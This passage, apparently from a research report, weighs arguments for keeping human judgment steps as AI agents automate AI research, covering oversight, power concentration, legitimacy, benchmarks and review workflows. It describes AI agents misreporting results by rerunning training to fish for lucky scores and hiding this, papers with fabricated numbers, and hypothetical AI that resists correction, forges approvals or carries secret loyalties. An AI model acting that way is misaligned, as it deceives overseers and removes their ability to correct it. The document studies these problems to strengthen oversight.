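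Bainbridge thought people could shut down a process by hand only if it could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that take seconds, she wanted reliable automatic shutdown. If that was impossible and failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. She also argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate and by methods that people can follow, even when this is less efficient.

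Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate how fast AI research might become if AI did all of it. Better software would provide more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software further, but each improvement would also be harder to find. Their simplest model combines the two effects:

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is software quality, c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The paper averages estimates from three areas of AI research to get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

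At ten times the current pace, agents could do in two weeks what now takes about twenty. If they kept working during a two-week safety review, the company might replace the model before reviewers finished assessing it. Making the agents wait would keep the review up to date.

The ratio λ/β is very uncertain. In two of the three areas, its 90 percent interval includes values below 1, which would mean progress slows over time. The calculation also ignores limits on computing power and data, either of which might prevent the acceleration.

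The model assumes that no task is left for people. Chan, Winter and colleagues list tasks that are hard to automate among the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion, and a judgment step kept on purpose would have a similar effect. If people take two weeks to decide whether to train each new generation of models, a company can't produce more than 26 generations a year, however fast its agents work. People who want the benefits of AI sooner, such as new medical treatments, will see the delay as a serious drawback.

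A more basic problem is that a capable enough AI might not wait for human approval. Lermen considers a misaligned system far more capable than people. It might misrepresent its intentions, resist correction and prevent its own replacement, leaving developers unable to pause it, retrain it or go back to an earlier model. A rule that agents must wait for approval wouldn't help if they could forge the approval or run elsewhere. The ability to stop is therefore most useful before people train such a system or give it wide access, and it depends on barriers that the agents can't remove.

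Someone can also abuse the power to stop. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except one it favours.

### Dispersed power

A large project normally needs the cooperation of many people, and any of them may refuse, resign or tell outsiders. This makes it harder for a few leaders to use the project for a purpose that most of the others would reject. Agents that do whatever they are told remove that obstacle.

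Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People trying to seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems that can do those jobs could make that cooperation unnecessary. The report also covers secret loyalties, in which someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, cite the report for the claim that automating key state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize power.

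An AI company leader who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a model would currently need other people's help. Someone would have to prepare the training data and adjust the graders, and the people who analyse the model would have to miss the loyalty or keep quiet about it. If AI agents did all of this work, one person with the right permissions might be able to do it alone.

A leader could also command far more workers. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, although they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. They also assume that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than current ones.

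Power can also shift without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI replaces that contribution, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if each replacement seemed sensible. An AI company that can't train its next model without its researchers has to take their safety concerns seriously. If it needs them only to approve what agents have done, it can more easily replace those who object.

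People have the most influence when a company needs their work. If an AI could make a decision just as well, a rule that reserves the decision for a person gives that person influence only as long as the rule lasts. Leaders who control the rule can change it or appoint a more compliant approver. Rules that only an outside body can change would be harder to get around.

Keeping a human in charge could even concentrate power. If one executive made all three of the main decisions and obedient agents did everything else, the research would still be under human control, but that one person could misuse it. The argument from dispersed power therefore supports dividing decisions among several people who don't depend on one another. Suppose a plan needs five people to agree and each has a one in three chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is about 13 percent,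 but it would be much higher if one leader had chosen all five for their loyalty.

An alternative is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, and Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring the AI they use to follow the law. This could replace some of the resistance that human staff provide. But whoever controls a model's training decides whether it will refuse, so several people would still need a say in what goes into that training.

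### Legitimacy

According to the argument from legitimacy, the right to decide whether to train or release a powerful model should belong to a person or institution that can answer for the outcome. The decision can expose many people to risk. If it goes badly, they can demand an explanation from an executive, sue a company or vote out a government that failed to regulate the company, but they can't do anything comparable to an AI system.

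Sánchez's comparison of clinical reasoning with and without decision software is a small example from medicine. In it, an identified, licensed doctor is responsible for an unassisted diagnosis, but when the software is used, responsibility is spread across the developers, the hospital that deployed it and the doctor who used it. If an AI research system made all three of the main decisions, it could create a responsibility gap.

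Bainbridge expected people to remain involved in automated systems partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems with no human component. That attitude may change as people get used to AI. The claim about rights doesn't depend on it, because people comfortable with automated decisions could still be entitled to make those decisions themselves.

A person can have a legitimate claim to make a decision without being the best judge. Voters may choose a worse economic policy than a panel of experts would, but most people still think the voters had a right to choose. Someone might reply that the people who face the risks care mainly about the result and would prefer whichever decision-maker is least likely to harm them. That reply is more convincing for a diagnosis, where nearly everyone wants the same outcome, than for a decision about how much risk to accept in return for faster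 progress.

It is much less clear that a company's own staff should make these decisions. Researchers and executives at a private company don't represent the public, and leaving a decision to them doesn't give the public a say. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider making broader input a condition of continued AI development. If the concern is legitimacy, a public body that sets limits on training may matter more than an employee who approves each run.

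People can also delegate a decision without giving up the right to make it, as voters do when they elect a legislature. Legitimacy may therefore require only that accountable people set the terms and can take the authority back. AI could then make many choices, as long as people could still reverse the arrangement.

### Which decisions each argument supports

The arguments don't apply equally to the three decisions that companies say people still make.

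| Argument | Choosing the problem | Interpreting the results | Deciding what goes into the next model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent checking | Somewhat, since people may think of questions that AIs overlook | Strongly | Strongly, as a check before a successor inherits the error |
| Retained skill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to stop | Little, unless agents must wait for each new problem | Little, unless the next experiment waits | Strongly |
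| Dispersed power | Yes, if several people share the choice | Indirectly, since people must know what is happening to object | Strongly, if several people share the choice |
| Legitimacy | Strongly | Little | Strongly |

Only the arguments from independent checking and retained skill support keeping all three human judgment steps, and independent checking offers limited support for keeping a human in choosing the problem. The ability to stop is mainly a reason to keep the human decision about what goes into the next model. Mistakes in the other two steps are usually easier to undo, so there is less reason to make agents wait for a human.

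Legitimacy is a weak reason to have humans interpret results, because whether a gain is real is a question of fact that an executive has no special right to settle. Deciding how much evidence is enough to release a model is different, because it involves choosing how much risk other people should bear.

The case for keeping human judgment is less direct for interpretation than for the decision about the next model, but that decision depends on interpretation. People can't refuse a training run because of a secret loyalty if no one has found it.

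### If AI becomes the better judge

An AI could be better than people on average and still miss things they catch. In the earlier example, the person missed four times as many flaws as the AI but still cut the number that got through by more than half. She would add nothing if the AI caught every flaw she caught. Even if she caught some that the AI missed, she might do more harm than good by rejecting many sound results for each flaw she stopped. The argument from independent checking therefore weakens as AI improves. The point at which it fails depends on how people's errors differ from the AI's, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

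Bainbridge identified a related problem long before modern AI. If a company uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the person monitoring it has no sound basis for choosing between the computer's decision and their own. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and thought people could at most judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable in general. A researcher monitoring AI agents this way might notice that they were ignoring safety problems, but not that they had misread a particular experiment.

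The argument that judgment steps preserve human skill also weakens, because few people need to be able to take over a job they would certainly do worse. They might still need the skill if the AI became unavailable or they stopped trusting it, just as a hospital needs staff who can work during a computer failure. That would justify regular practice, but it wouldn't justify having people make most of the decisions.

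The other three arguments don't require people to be better judges. The ability to stop an AI may even become more important, because an AI that is excellent at predicting which experiments will work could still have aims that its developers didn't intend. Its predictions wouldn't be good evidence of those aims. If people could verify its aims reliably, being able to stop it would matter less, but Lermen's problem of finding a trustworthy overseer also applies to that verification.

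The argument for dispersing power holds even if the AI is both capable and perfectly obedient, because an obedient AI can serve a small group against everyone else, and a more capable one would let that group do more. The argument from legitimacy also holds, although people would have fewer decisions to make if they chose to delegate some. These arguments mainly support having accountable people share a small number of decisions about goals, large training runs and access to powerful models, and making AI systems wait for those decisions. They offer little reason to have a person approve every experiment.

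## The argument that human judgment steps become useless or harmful

If AI becomes the better judge of research, a careful human reviewer could make the decisions worse. People who want to drop judgment steps as AI improves rely on four claims:

- AI will overtake people at the judgments that research requires.
- When a worse judge overrules a better one, decisions get worse on average.
- Waiting for people has costs, including slower research on safety.
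- A step at which nobody really decides makes others believe that someone has checked.

If the claim about AI's judgment were the only true one, a company could keep its human steps as a harmless formality. The other claims are reasons to think those steps would do damage.

The argument can hold for one decision and fail for another. For example, AI may be better than humans at choosing which training mixture to try next but worse at judging whether a model is safe to build on.

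### The next-step test

Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation better than the researcher running it. The test used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposed step was better than the researcher's.

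Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was beating it 64 percent of the time.

Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures don't mean that Claude had become the better judge. A model exactly as good as the researcher should win more than half of such comparisons, because they leave out the times she chose well. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

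Anthropic says that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses it mainly to track progress from one model to the next. Others have drawn stronger conclusions from it. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes how Anthropic chose the moments, but still takes a score of 50 percent to mean that a researcher's taste is no better than the AI's.

A rough calculation combines the two sets. Suppose a share p of a researcher's choices are as weak as those in the first set, the rest are as strong as those in the second, and Mythos Preview wins 20 percent of the strong ones:

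model's overall win rate = 0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

This reaches 50 percent when p is about 0.68, so researchers would have to be wrong in roughly two out of three decisions before Mythos Preview was the better judge overall.

The judging was also imperfect because the judge had information about where the person's choice had led but had to estimate the outcome of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. A Claude judge might also be biased toward advice that resembles its own, although the low score on the strong moments is evidence against a large bias. The test's best evidence is the rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months, which supports a prediction that AI will overtake people more than a claim that it already has.

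### Choosing experiments for a fixed goal

AI may already outperform human experts when someone has set the problem and the results are easy to score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts set the standard. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

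The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small. The model's runs cost about one-thirtieth as much as the experts' on average.

Since December 2025, the efficiency with which the best models reach a given score has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the tasks to give quick feedback and be easy to verify. Their results are good evidence that AI can choose experiments that raise a score, but the models did not choose what the score measured.

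Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage in the study where agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that the human ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the researchers.

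This comparison strongly favours the agents because they could see their scores and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea once. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, the highest of that many noisy scores would typically be more than two standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison of agents and people.

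Chen and colleagues' other experiment is more informative about judgment steps. In 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea and had to try it before they could abandon it, while in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving each of five parallel agents a different human idea didn't help either. On the two behaviours with reported novelty ratings, an AI judge found the human ideas no more novel than the agents' winning methods.

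People still contributed to both groups, because they chose the benchmarks and all the agents read a survey of earlier research. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The newest title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. A new or very rare kind of failure may have no benchmark, so agents like these would have no score to improve.

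### Where agents' judgment still falls short

Agents do much worse when they have to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an evaluation called InnovationEval, in which they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new technique for training a language model further after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

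By a generous estimate, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. Adjusting for how much its method slowed training reduced that to 15 percent. The method also seemed to be a copy of existing ones. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned these reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Re-running the same model in the hope of a lucky score also accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating in Chen and colleagues' study.

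InnovationEval so far covers only one technique, SDPO, which is a high standard for the agents because most human research ideas don't work as well. It also doesn't isolate judgment. GPT-6 Astra apparently remembered SDPO from its training data and still didn't match the original result, so part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea. The misleading write-ups are more relevant here, because someone has to notice them before the next round of research builds on them.

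The agents whose papers the original authors rejected in the NeurIPS test also misjudged evidence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, then quickly abandoned them because of poor or artificial data. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that when several AI tools reviewed the agents' drafts, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool.

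Models also disagree with experts about which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other experts. Most models did no better than chance.

That gap may be weaker evidence about human judgment than it seems. Before filtering, the experts agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The benchmark kept only pairs where a researcher was confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the results show that models don't share the experts' preferences without showing that those preferences lead to better research.

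At OpenAI, the human lead in ideas has started to shrink in initial training. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes...* (2026) summarises the company's November account of who came up with the core ideas behind two models. Researchers working on initial training credited people with every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long, while others said agents lacked research taste.

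### When a weaker judge overrules a stronger one

Suppose an AI is right in 90 percent of choices between two options, and a person is right in 70 percent. If their errors are independent, 100 decisions would divide like this on average:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI right** | 63 | 27 |
| **AI wrong** | 7 | 3 |

If the person always overrides the AI when they disagree, accuracy falls from the AI's 90 percent to her own 70 percent. They disagree on 34 of the 100 decisions, and she is right in only 7 of those, or about 21 percent. If she overrides the AI in a random half of the disagreements, accuracy is still only 80 percent.

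Independence affects how often the human judge and the AI disagree, but not which of them is right more often when they do. Decisions that both get right or both get wrong affect their accuracy equally, so she can be right in most disagreements only if she is more accurate overall. The claim that a less accurate judge makes results worse is therefore correct if she overrides the AI whenever she disagrees, at least when all errors are equally harmful.

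She can still improve the decisions if she can tell which disagreements to act on. Suppose she overrides the AI only when she has found a specific problem, such as test questions in the training data. If she then corrects four of its errors and reverses two of its correct decisions, accuracy rises to 92 percent. She could also respond to a disagreement by running another check instead of overruling the AI. The 34 disagreements contain 7 of the AI's 10 errors, so rechecking about a third of the decisions could expose most of the errors.

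Both options become less useful as the AI improves. If it were right 99 percent of the time, she would still disagree with it on about 30 decisions in 100. She would be right in only about 2 percent of those disagreements, so nearly all the extra checks would be wasted.

### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse, as the calculation above predicts.

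A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would unaided, so the result doesn't imply that AI fails to help people. The average also covers many kinds of task, and the experiments predate agents that can run whole research projects.

In more recent AI research, human starting ideas made no difference in Chen and colleagues' study, but vague suggestions helped Wen and colleagues' agents, and brief guidance helped in Prolific's chatbot experiment. People helped most when they widened the search or noticed that it had stalled.

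Chess is the usual example of a human-computer team that was better than either member. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but for some years afterwards people working with chess programs could still do better than programs alone. In a 2005 open online tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov attributed their success to a better way of working with the machines rather than skill at chess.

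Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one will usually make a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, most games at the highest level now end in draws. It is hard to tell what the people add, since two strong programs playing without them would probably draw too.

The same could happen to people who help agents choose experiments. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed goal, and both players can verify the result of every game. Its history supports removing people from decisions about how to reach a well-measured goal. We can learn little from it about which goal to choose, or whether to trust a score that the agent may have found a way to exploit.

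### Rare errors that cost a great deal

Counting correct decisions treats a wasted afternoon and a corrupted model as equal errors. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if she sometimes stops a disaster. Her check pays for itself if:

f × c × L > (1 − f) × w × F + D

Here f is how often a serious error reaches her, c is the share of those errors she catches, and L is the loss from each one she misses. On the other side, w is the share of sound decisions she wrongly stops, F is the loss from each false alarm, and D is the loss from the time she spends and the delay.

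Suppose 1 in 1,000 changes to a training run contains an error that would cost $100 million. A human reviewer wrongly stops 2 percent of sound changes. Each false alarm costs $250,000, and her time and the delay cost $5,000 per change. All these numbers are invented. The table shows the average value of one check when she catches 30 percent of serious errors and when she catches 5 percent.

| | Catches 30% | Catches 5% |
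| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss avoided | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | about $5,000 | about $5,000 |
| Cost of time and delay | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net value | about +$20,000 | about −$5,000 |

The answer changes when her detection rate falls below about 10 percent. That could happen even if the formal procedure stays the same, for example if she has more changes to read or if errors become harder to recognise. A company that never measures the detection rate can't know which column applies to it.

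Redistributing the same review effort can also change whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose 80 percent of the serious errors occur in 5 percent of the changes, such as those to graders and training data. In that group, 1.6 percent of changes contain a serious error, and a reviewer who catches only 5 percent of those errors prevents an average loss of $80,000 per check. In the remaining changes, a reviewer who catches 30 percent of the serious errors prevents an average loss of only about $6,300 per check, which is less than the check costs.

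The formula can't settle arguments about catastrophe, because nobody knows how often catastrophic errors occur or how to value the loss. If the assumed loss is large enough, almost any check seems worthwhile, even one that catches one error in a thousand. It is more useful to compare the human check with other ways to spend the same time and money, such as a better automated check or a closer review of fewer changes. Only errors that these alternatives would miss should count in the human reviewer's favour.

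### The cost of waiting

Delay from human decisions matters more as agents get faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 10 days of human decisions. If agents do everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and human decisions take more than half of that time. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't finish it in fewer than 10 days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it already sees signs of it in human code review. Anthropic also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue.

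A long wait for a person is hardest to justify in work with objective measures. The Decoder reported that Karpathy advises researchers to take themselves out of the loop in such work.

The delay can also hold back work that makes AI safer. Wen and colleagues say that alignment research has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour they paid researchers. In an early test of agents on a more realistic problem, they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to improve the behaviour of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The score covered only ten kinds of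 failure, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe.

If each of those solutions had required human approval, and each approval had taken a day, the work would have taken most of two months. Requiring human approval for every safety experiment could therefore increase the risk it is supposed to reduce, especially if other research continues at full speed.

But a pause before training a more capable model can give safety researchers time to catch up. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because the hardest alignment failures may appear only over days of agentic work, which makes them slow to study. Anthropic writes that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but warns that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. The argument from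 delay is stronger against frequent small approvals within safety research than against an occasional decision about whether to train a stronger model.

### False assurance

An empty step can make research less safe by changing what other people do. Suppose engineers' ordinary checks catch 50 of every 100 serious errors. The company then adds a final approver, and the engineers catch only 40 because they relax, knowing someone else will look. The total falls to 43 if the approver catches 5 percent of the remaining 60, but rises to 58 if she catches 30 percent. These numbers are also invented, and it is unclear how much engineers at AI companies relax when someone else has to approve their work.

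The InnovationEval submissions show what an empty step would let through. Someone who approved Fable 5's technique after reading only its write-up would have endorsed a method that didn't work. Later teams might have trusted the result more because a person had signed off on it.

Removing the person doesn't guarantee more accurate assurance, because an automated check can also give people too much confidence. Anthropic found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website before they reached users. This improves on the human work that had let those bugs through, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them. False assurance is a reason to remove untested checks, whether a person or an AI does them.

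### Which steps the argument defeats

The argument holds for routine human approval of experiments that agents can repeat easily and score reliably. Agents are already strong at this work, waiting for approval quickly adds up, and a mistake usually does little harm. The argument also holds for requiring agents to start from a person's preferred method when the problem and its measures are well defined. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from this requirement, though a person may still help when a search gets stuck.

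A signature from someone without the time or information to judge is even harder to defend. Her judgment never affects the result, so the signature serves no purpose even if people remain better judges than AI. A company can fix this by giving her the time and information she needs, so the argument doesn't show that it should hand the decision to an AI.

Human interpretation of important results is still useful for now, because agents draw weak conclusions and exaggerate their findings, and people can catch some of those errors. This reason depends on agents' current abilities, so it could stop applying within a few model generations. If it does, a person who reads every result and overrules the AI whenever she disagrees will do harm. Someone who investigates a few suspicious results may still be useful, as long as she finds enough serious errors to justify the time.

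The choice of goals and measures is harder to assess. TasteVal and the study by Chen and colleagues both left that choice to people, so neither tested whether AI would choose better. Even a much better AI judge wouldn't settle the question when people disagree about what the research should achieve, because there may be no correct answer to find.

Human decisions about large training runs and what enters the next model are also among the hardest steps to argue against. They are infrequent, so waiting for them causes relatively little delay, and an error can have very serious consequences. But they are justified as a way of catching errors only if the people making them catch some. Evidence that AI has better judgment wouldn't by itself refute the arguments for keeping them that rest on dispersed power, legitimacy and the ability to stop.

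## Research workflows that keep human judgment substantive

Whether a human step catches errors depends largely on how a company organises the work around it. The table lists eight design choices, each meant to prevent a different way that a human decision can become a formality.

| Design choice | Failure it is meant to prevent | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few checkpoints, at consequential decisions | Reviewers tire of constant requests and approve without looking | Errors elsewhere get no review |
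| Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's | The AI's answer pulls the reviewer towards it | Extra minutes and some annoyance |
| Access to raw results | A summary omits the evidence of a mistake | Reading time |
| Blind replication | A lucky run or a persuasive write-up passes for a finding | Computing power and labour |
| Random audits | Serious cases that software ranks low never reach a person | Most audits find nothing |
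| Planted errors | Nobody knows how many flaws reviewers miss | Preparing the errors and removing them afterwards |
| Real authority to stop | Someone sees a problem but can't act on it | False alarms |
| Regular unaided work | Reviewers lose the skill to judge | Slower work |

### Few checkpoints at consequential decisions

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people for fewer decisions and choose carefully which ones to ask for. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human intervention to see where it helps.

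AutoResearchClaw is a system of AI agents that takes a research idea through 23 stages, including searching the literature, running experiments, writing a paper and checking its citations. For this comparison, it worked on ten small machine learning topics, such as how best to tune one kind of prediction model. It attempted each topic once at each level of intervention. The guidance came from scripted expert comments, so no live researchers took part.

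Each paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptable. Thirteen of the 70 attempts were invalid, 11 of them because the system refused to draft a paper without usable measurements. The percentages in the table are shares of valid attempts.

| Mode | Where the guidance came in | Interventions | Valid attempts | Mean quality | Acceptable papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
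| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 2 (25%) |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 3 | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 5 (50%) |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 3 (37.5%) |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, paper draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 3 (50%) |
| CoPilot | All six stages covered by Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment | 6 | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 7 (87.5%) |
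| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 3 (42.9%) |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage, mostly as bare approvals | 23 | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 5 (50%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that human guidance at a few important points consistently beats both full automation and approval at every stage. They think CoPilot did best because it included guidance in both halves of a project. Early guidance made experiments feasible, for example by cutting a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late guidance kept a paper's claims in line with its measurements, but it couldn't supply evidence the experiments hadn't produced.

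The figures support a weaker conclusion. Counting invalid attempts as failures, CoPilot produced seven acceptable papers from ten topics, while Gate-Only and Step-by-Step produced five each. A difference of two papers could easily be chance. The 2.16-point quality gap between CoPilot and Step-by-Step on matched topics is more impressive, but the explanation for it is doubtful. Liu and colleagues say that bare approvals at unimportant stages add noise. But they also say that every mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step got everything CoPilot got at the six important stages. For their explanation to hold, approvals with no content must have made the papers much worse. The paper also reports different numbers of interventions for the two modes, 19 and 29 in its text but 6 and 23 in its table.

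A script doesn't get tired, so the experiment couldn't test approval fatigue, which is the main reason to expect fewer checkpoints to help real reviewers. In a separate test on 25 topics, which covered only the experiments and their analysis, CoPilot's advantage over full automation was also modest: AI models scored them 0.648 and 0.596 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison of seven modes is reasonable evidence that six well-chosen pieces of advice can do at least as well as 23 interventions, but it only weakly supports the claim that closer oversight does harm.

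AutoResearchClaw can also choose its own checkpoints. Its SmartPause feature consults the researcher when the system's confidence is low, and it adapts to her record, pausing more often at stages where she frequently overrides the agents and letting them proceed where she nearly always approves. This saves her attention if the agents are reliable at those stages. But she may be approving their work because she has stopped checking it, and SmartPause would then remove checkpoints that should be fixed instead.

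### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

In the long-task example, the researcher could look at the scores, write down whether she thinks the gain is real and how sure she is, and only then open the agent's analysis. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes the person think instead of accepting the answer automatically. Other versions withhold information for a while or until the person asks for it.

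In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance on AI, compared with simply showing people an explanation for each recommendation. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People also tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. A company that lets reviewers vote on their software might therefore drop the version that works best.

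In later studies, making people do more of the thinking didn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In another study it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but the complete solution worked better still.

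*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies of overreliance use multiple-choice questions with a correct answer. Reviewing research is less clear-cut, and a reviewer may have no view worth recording until she has spent an hour with the data. The technique of recording a view probably transfers best to narrow questions, such as whether a gain will survive a repeat run. Her answer should also be specific enough to be wrong, because "looks promising" would fit almost anything the agent wrote.

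The layout of a screen can affect how much judgment a researcher exercises. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a 2026 research agenda on LessWrong, describes its author's tendency to accept one of the next steps an agent suggests instead of typing a different one. It proposes moving the free-text option from the bottom of the list to the top.

### Access to raw results

The laboratory scientists caught an agent using one fruit fly to represent a whole group only because they had its steps as well as its answer. An error from AutoResearchClaw is even easier to see in the raw results. One of its topics was cross-validation, a family of methods that estimate how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding some data back. The fully automatic run compared eight of these methods and recorded zero bias and zero variance for all of them, so the paper had no basis for ranking them.

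The system has software that compares the numbers in a paper with the logged measurements. The paper passed this comparison because the zeros were real measurements. A person who opened the results would have seen eight identical rows and known that something was wrong. In the CoPilot run, the scripted guidance included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results, and the resulting paper scored 8 instead of 4. A live researcher would have had to think of that check herself.

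Quality scores can also be higher for papers with made-up numbers. When Liu and colleagues removed the software that checks the numbers, the number of papers rated acceptable rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained values that did not appear in any measurement record.

An agent's own account of how it reached its answer is a poor substitute for the record. Passi and Singh warn that such accounts can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They prefer software that lets a reviewer click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. One commenter on the LessWrong agenda found that it also partly helped to tell agents to report only the data, without interpretation. The agents then became less inclined to draw premature conclusions or rush into larger experiments.

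Checking also has to be quick. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task oneself. A reviewer with an hour therefore needs raw results in a form she can check quickly, such as a plot of every run or a table of every test task whose outcome changed. She should still have the complete log in case the plot looks odd. It also matters who designs the plot, because if the agent does, it is again choosing what she sees.

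### Blind replication

In a blind replication, someone repeats the work without knowing what the first attempt found. How much to repeat depends on the suspected mistake. Rerunning the same code with different random numbers exposes a lucky result, such as the ones the InnovationEval agents kept after rerunning their training. It wouldn't expose the substitute fly, because the same code would probably pick the same fly. To catch that, a second person or agent has to write a new analysis from the original data. If the experiment measured the wrong thing, only a different experiment will help.

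Zheng and colleagues apply a similar principle to critics. A critic needs the claim, the evidence and the methods, but not necessarily the first researcher's full interpretation, which could keep the critic from considering other explanations.

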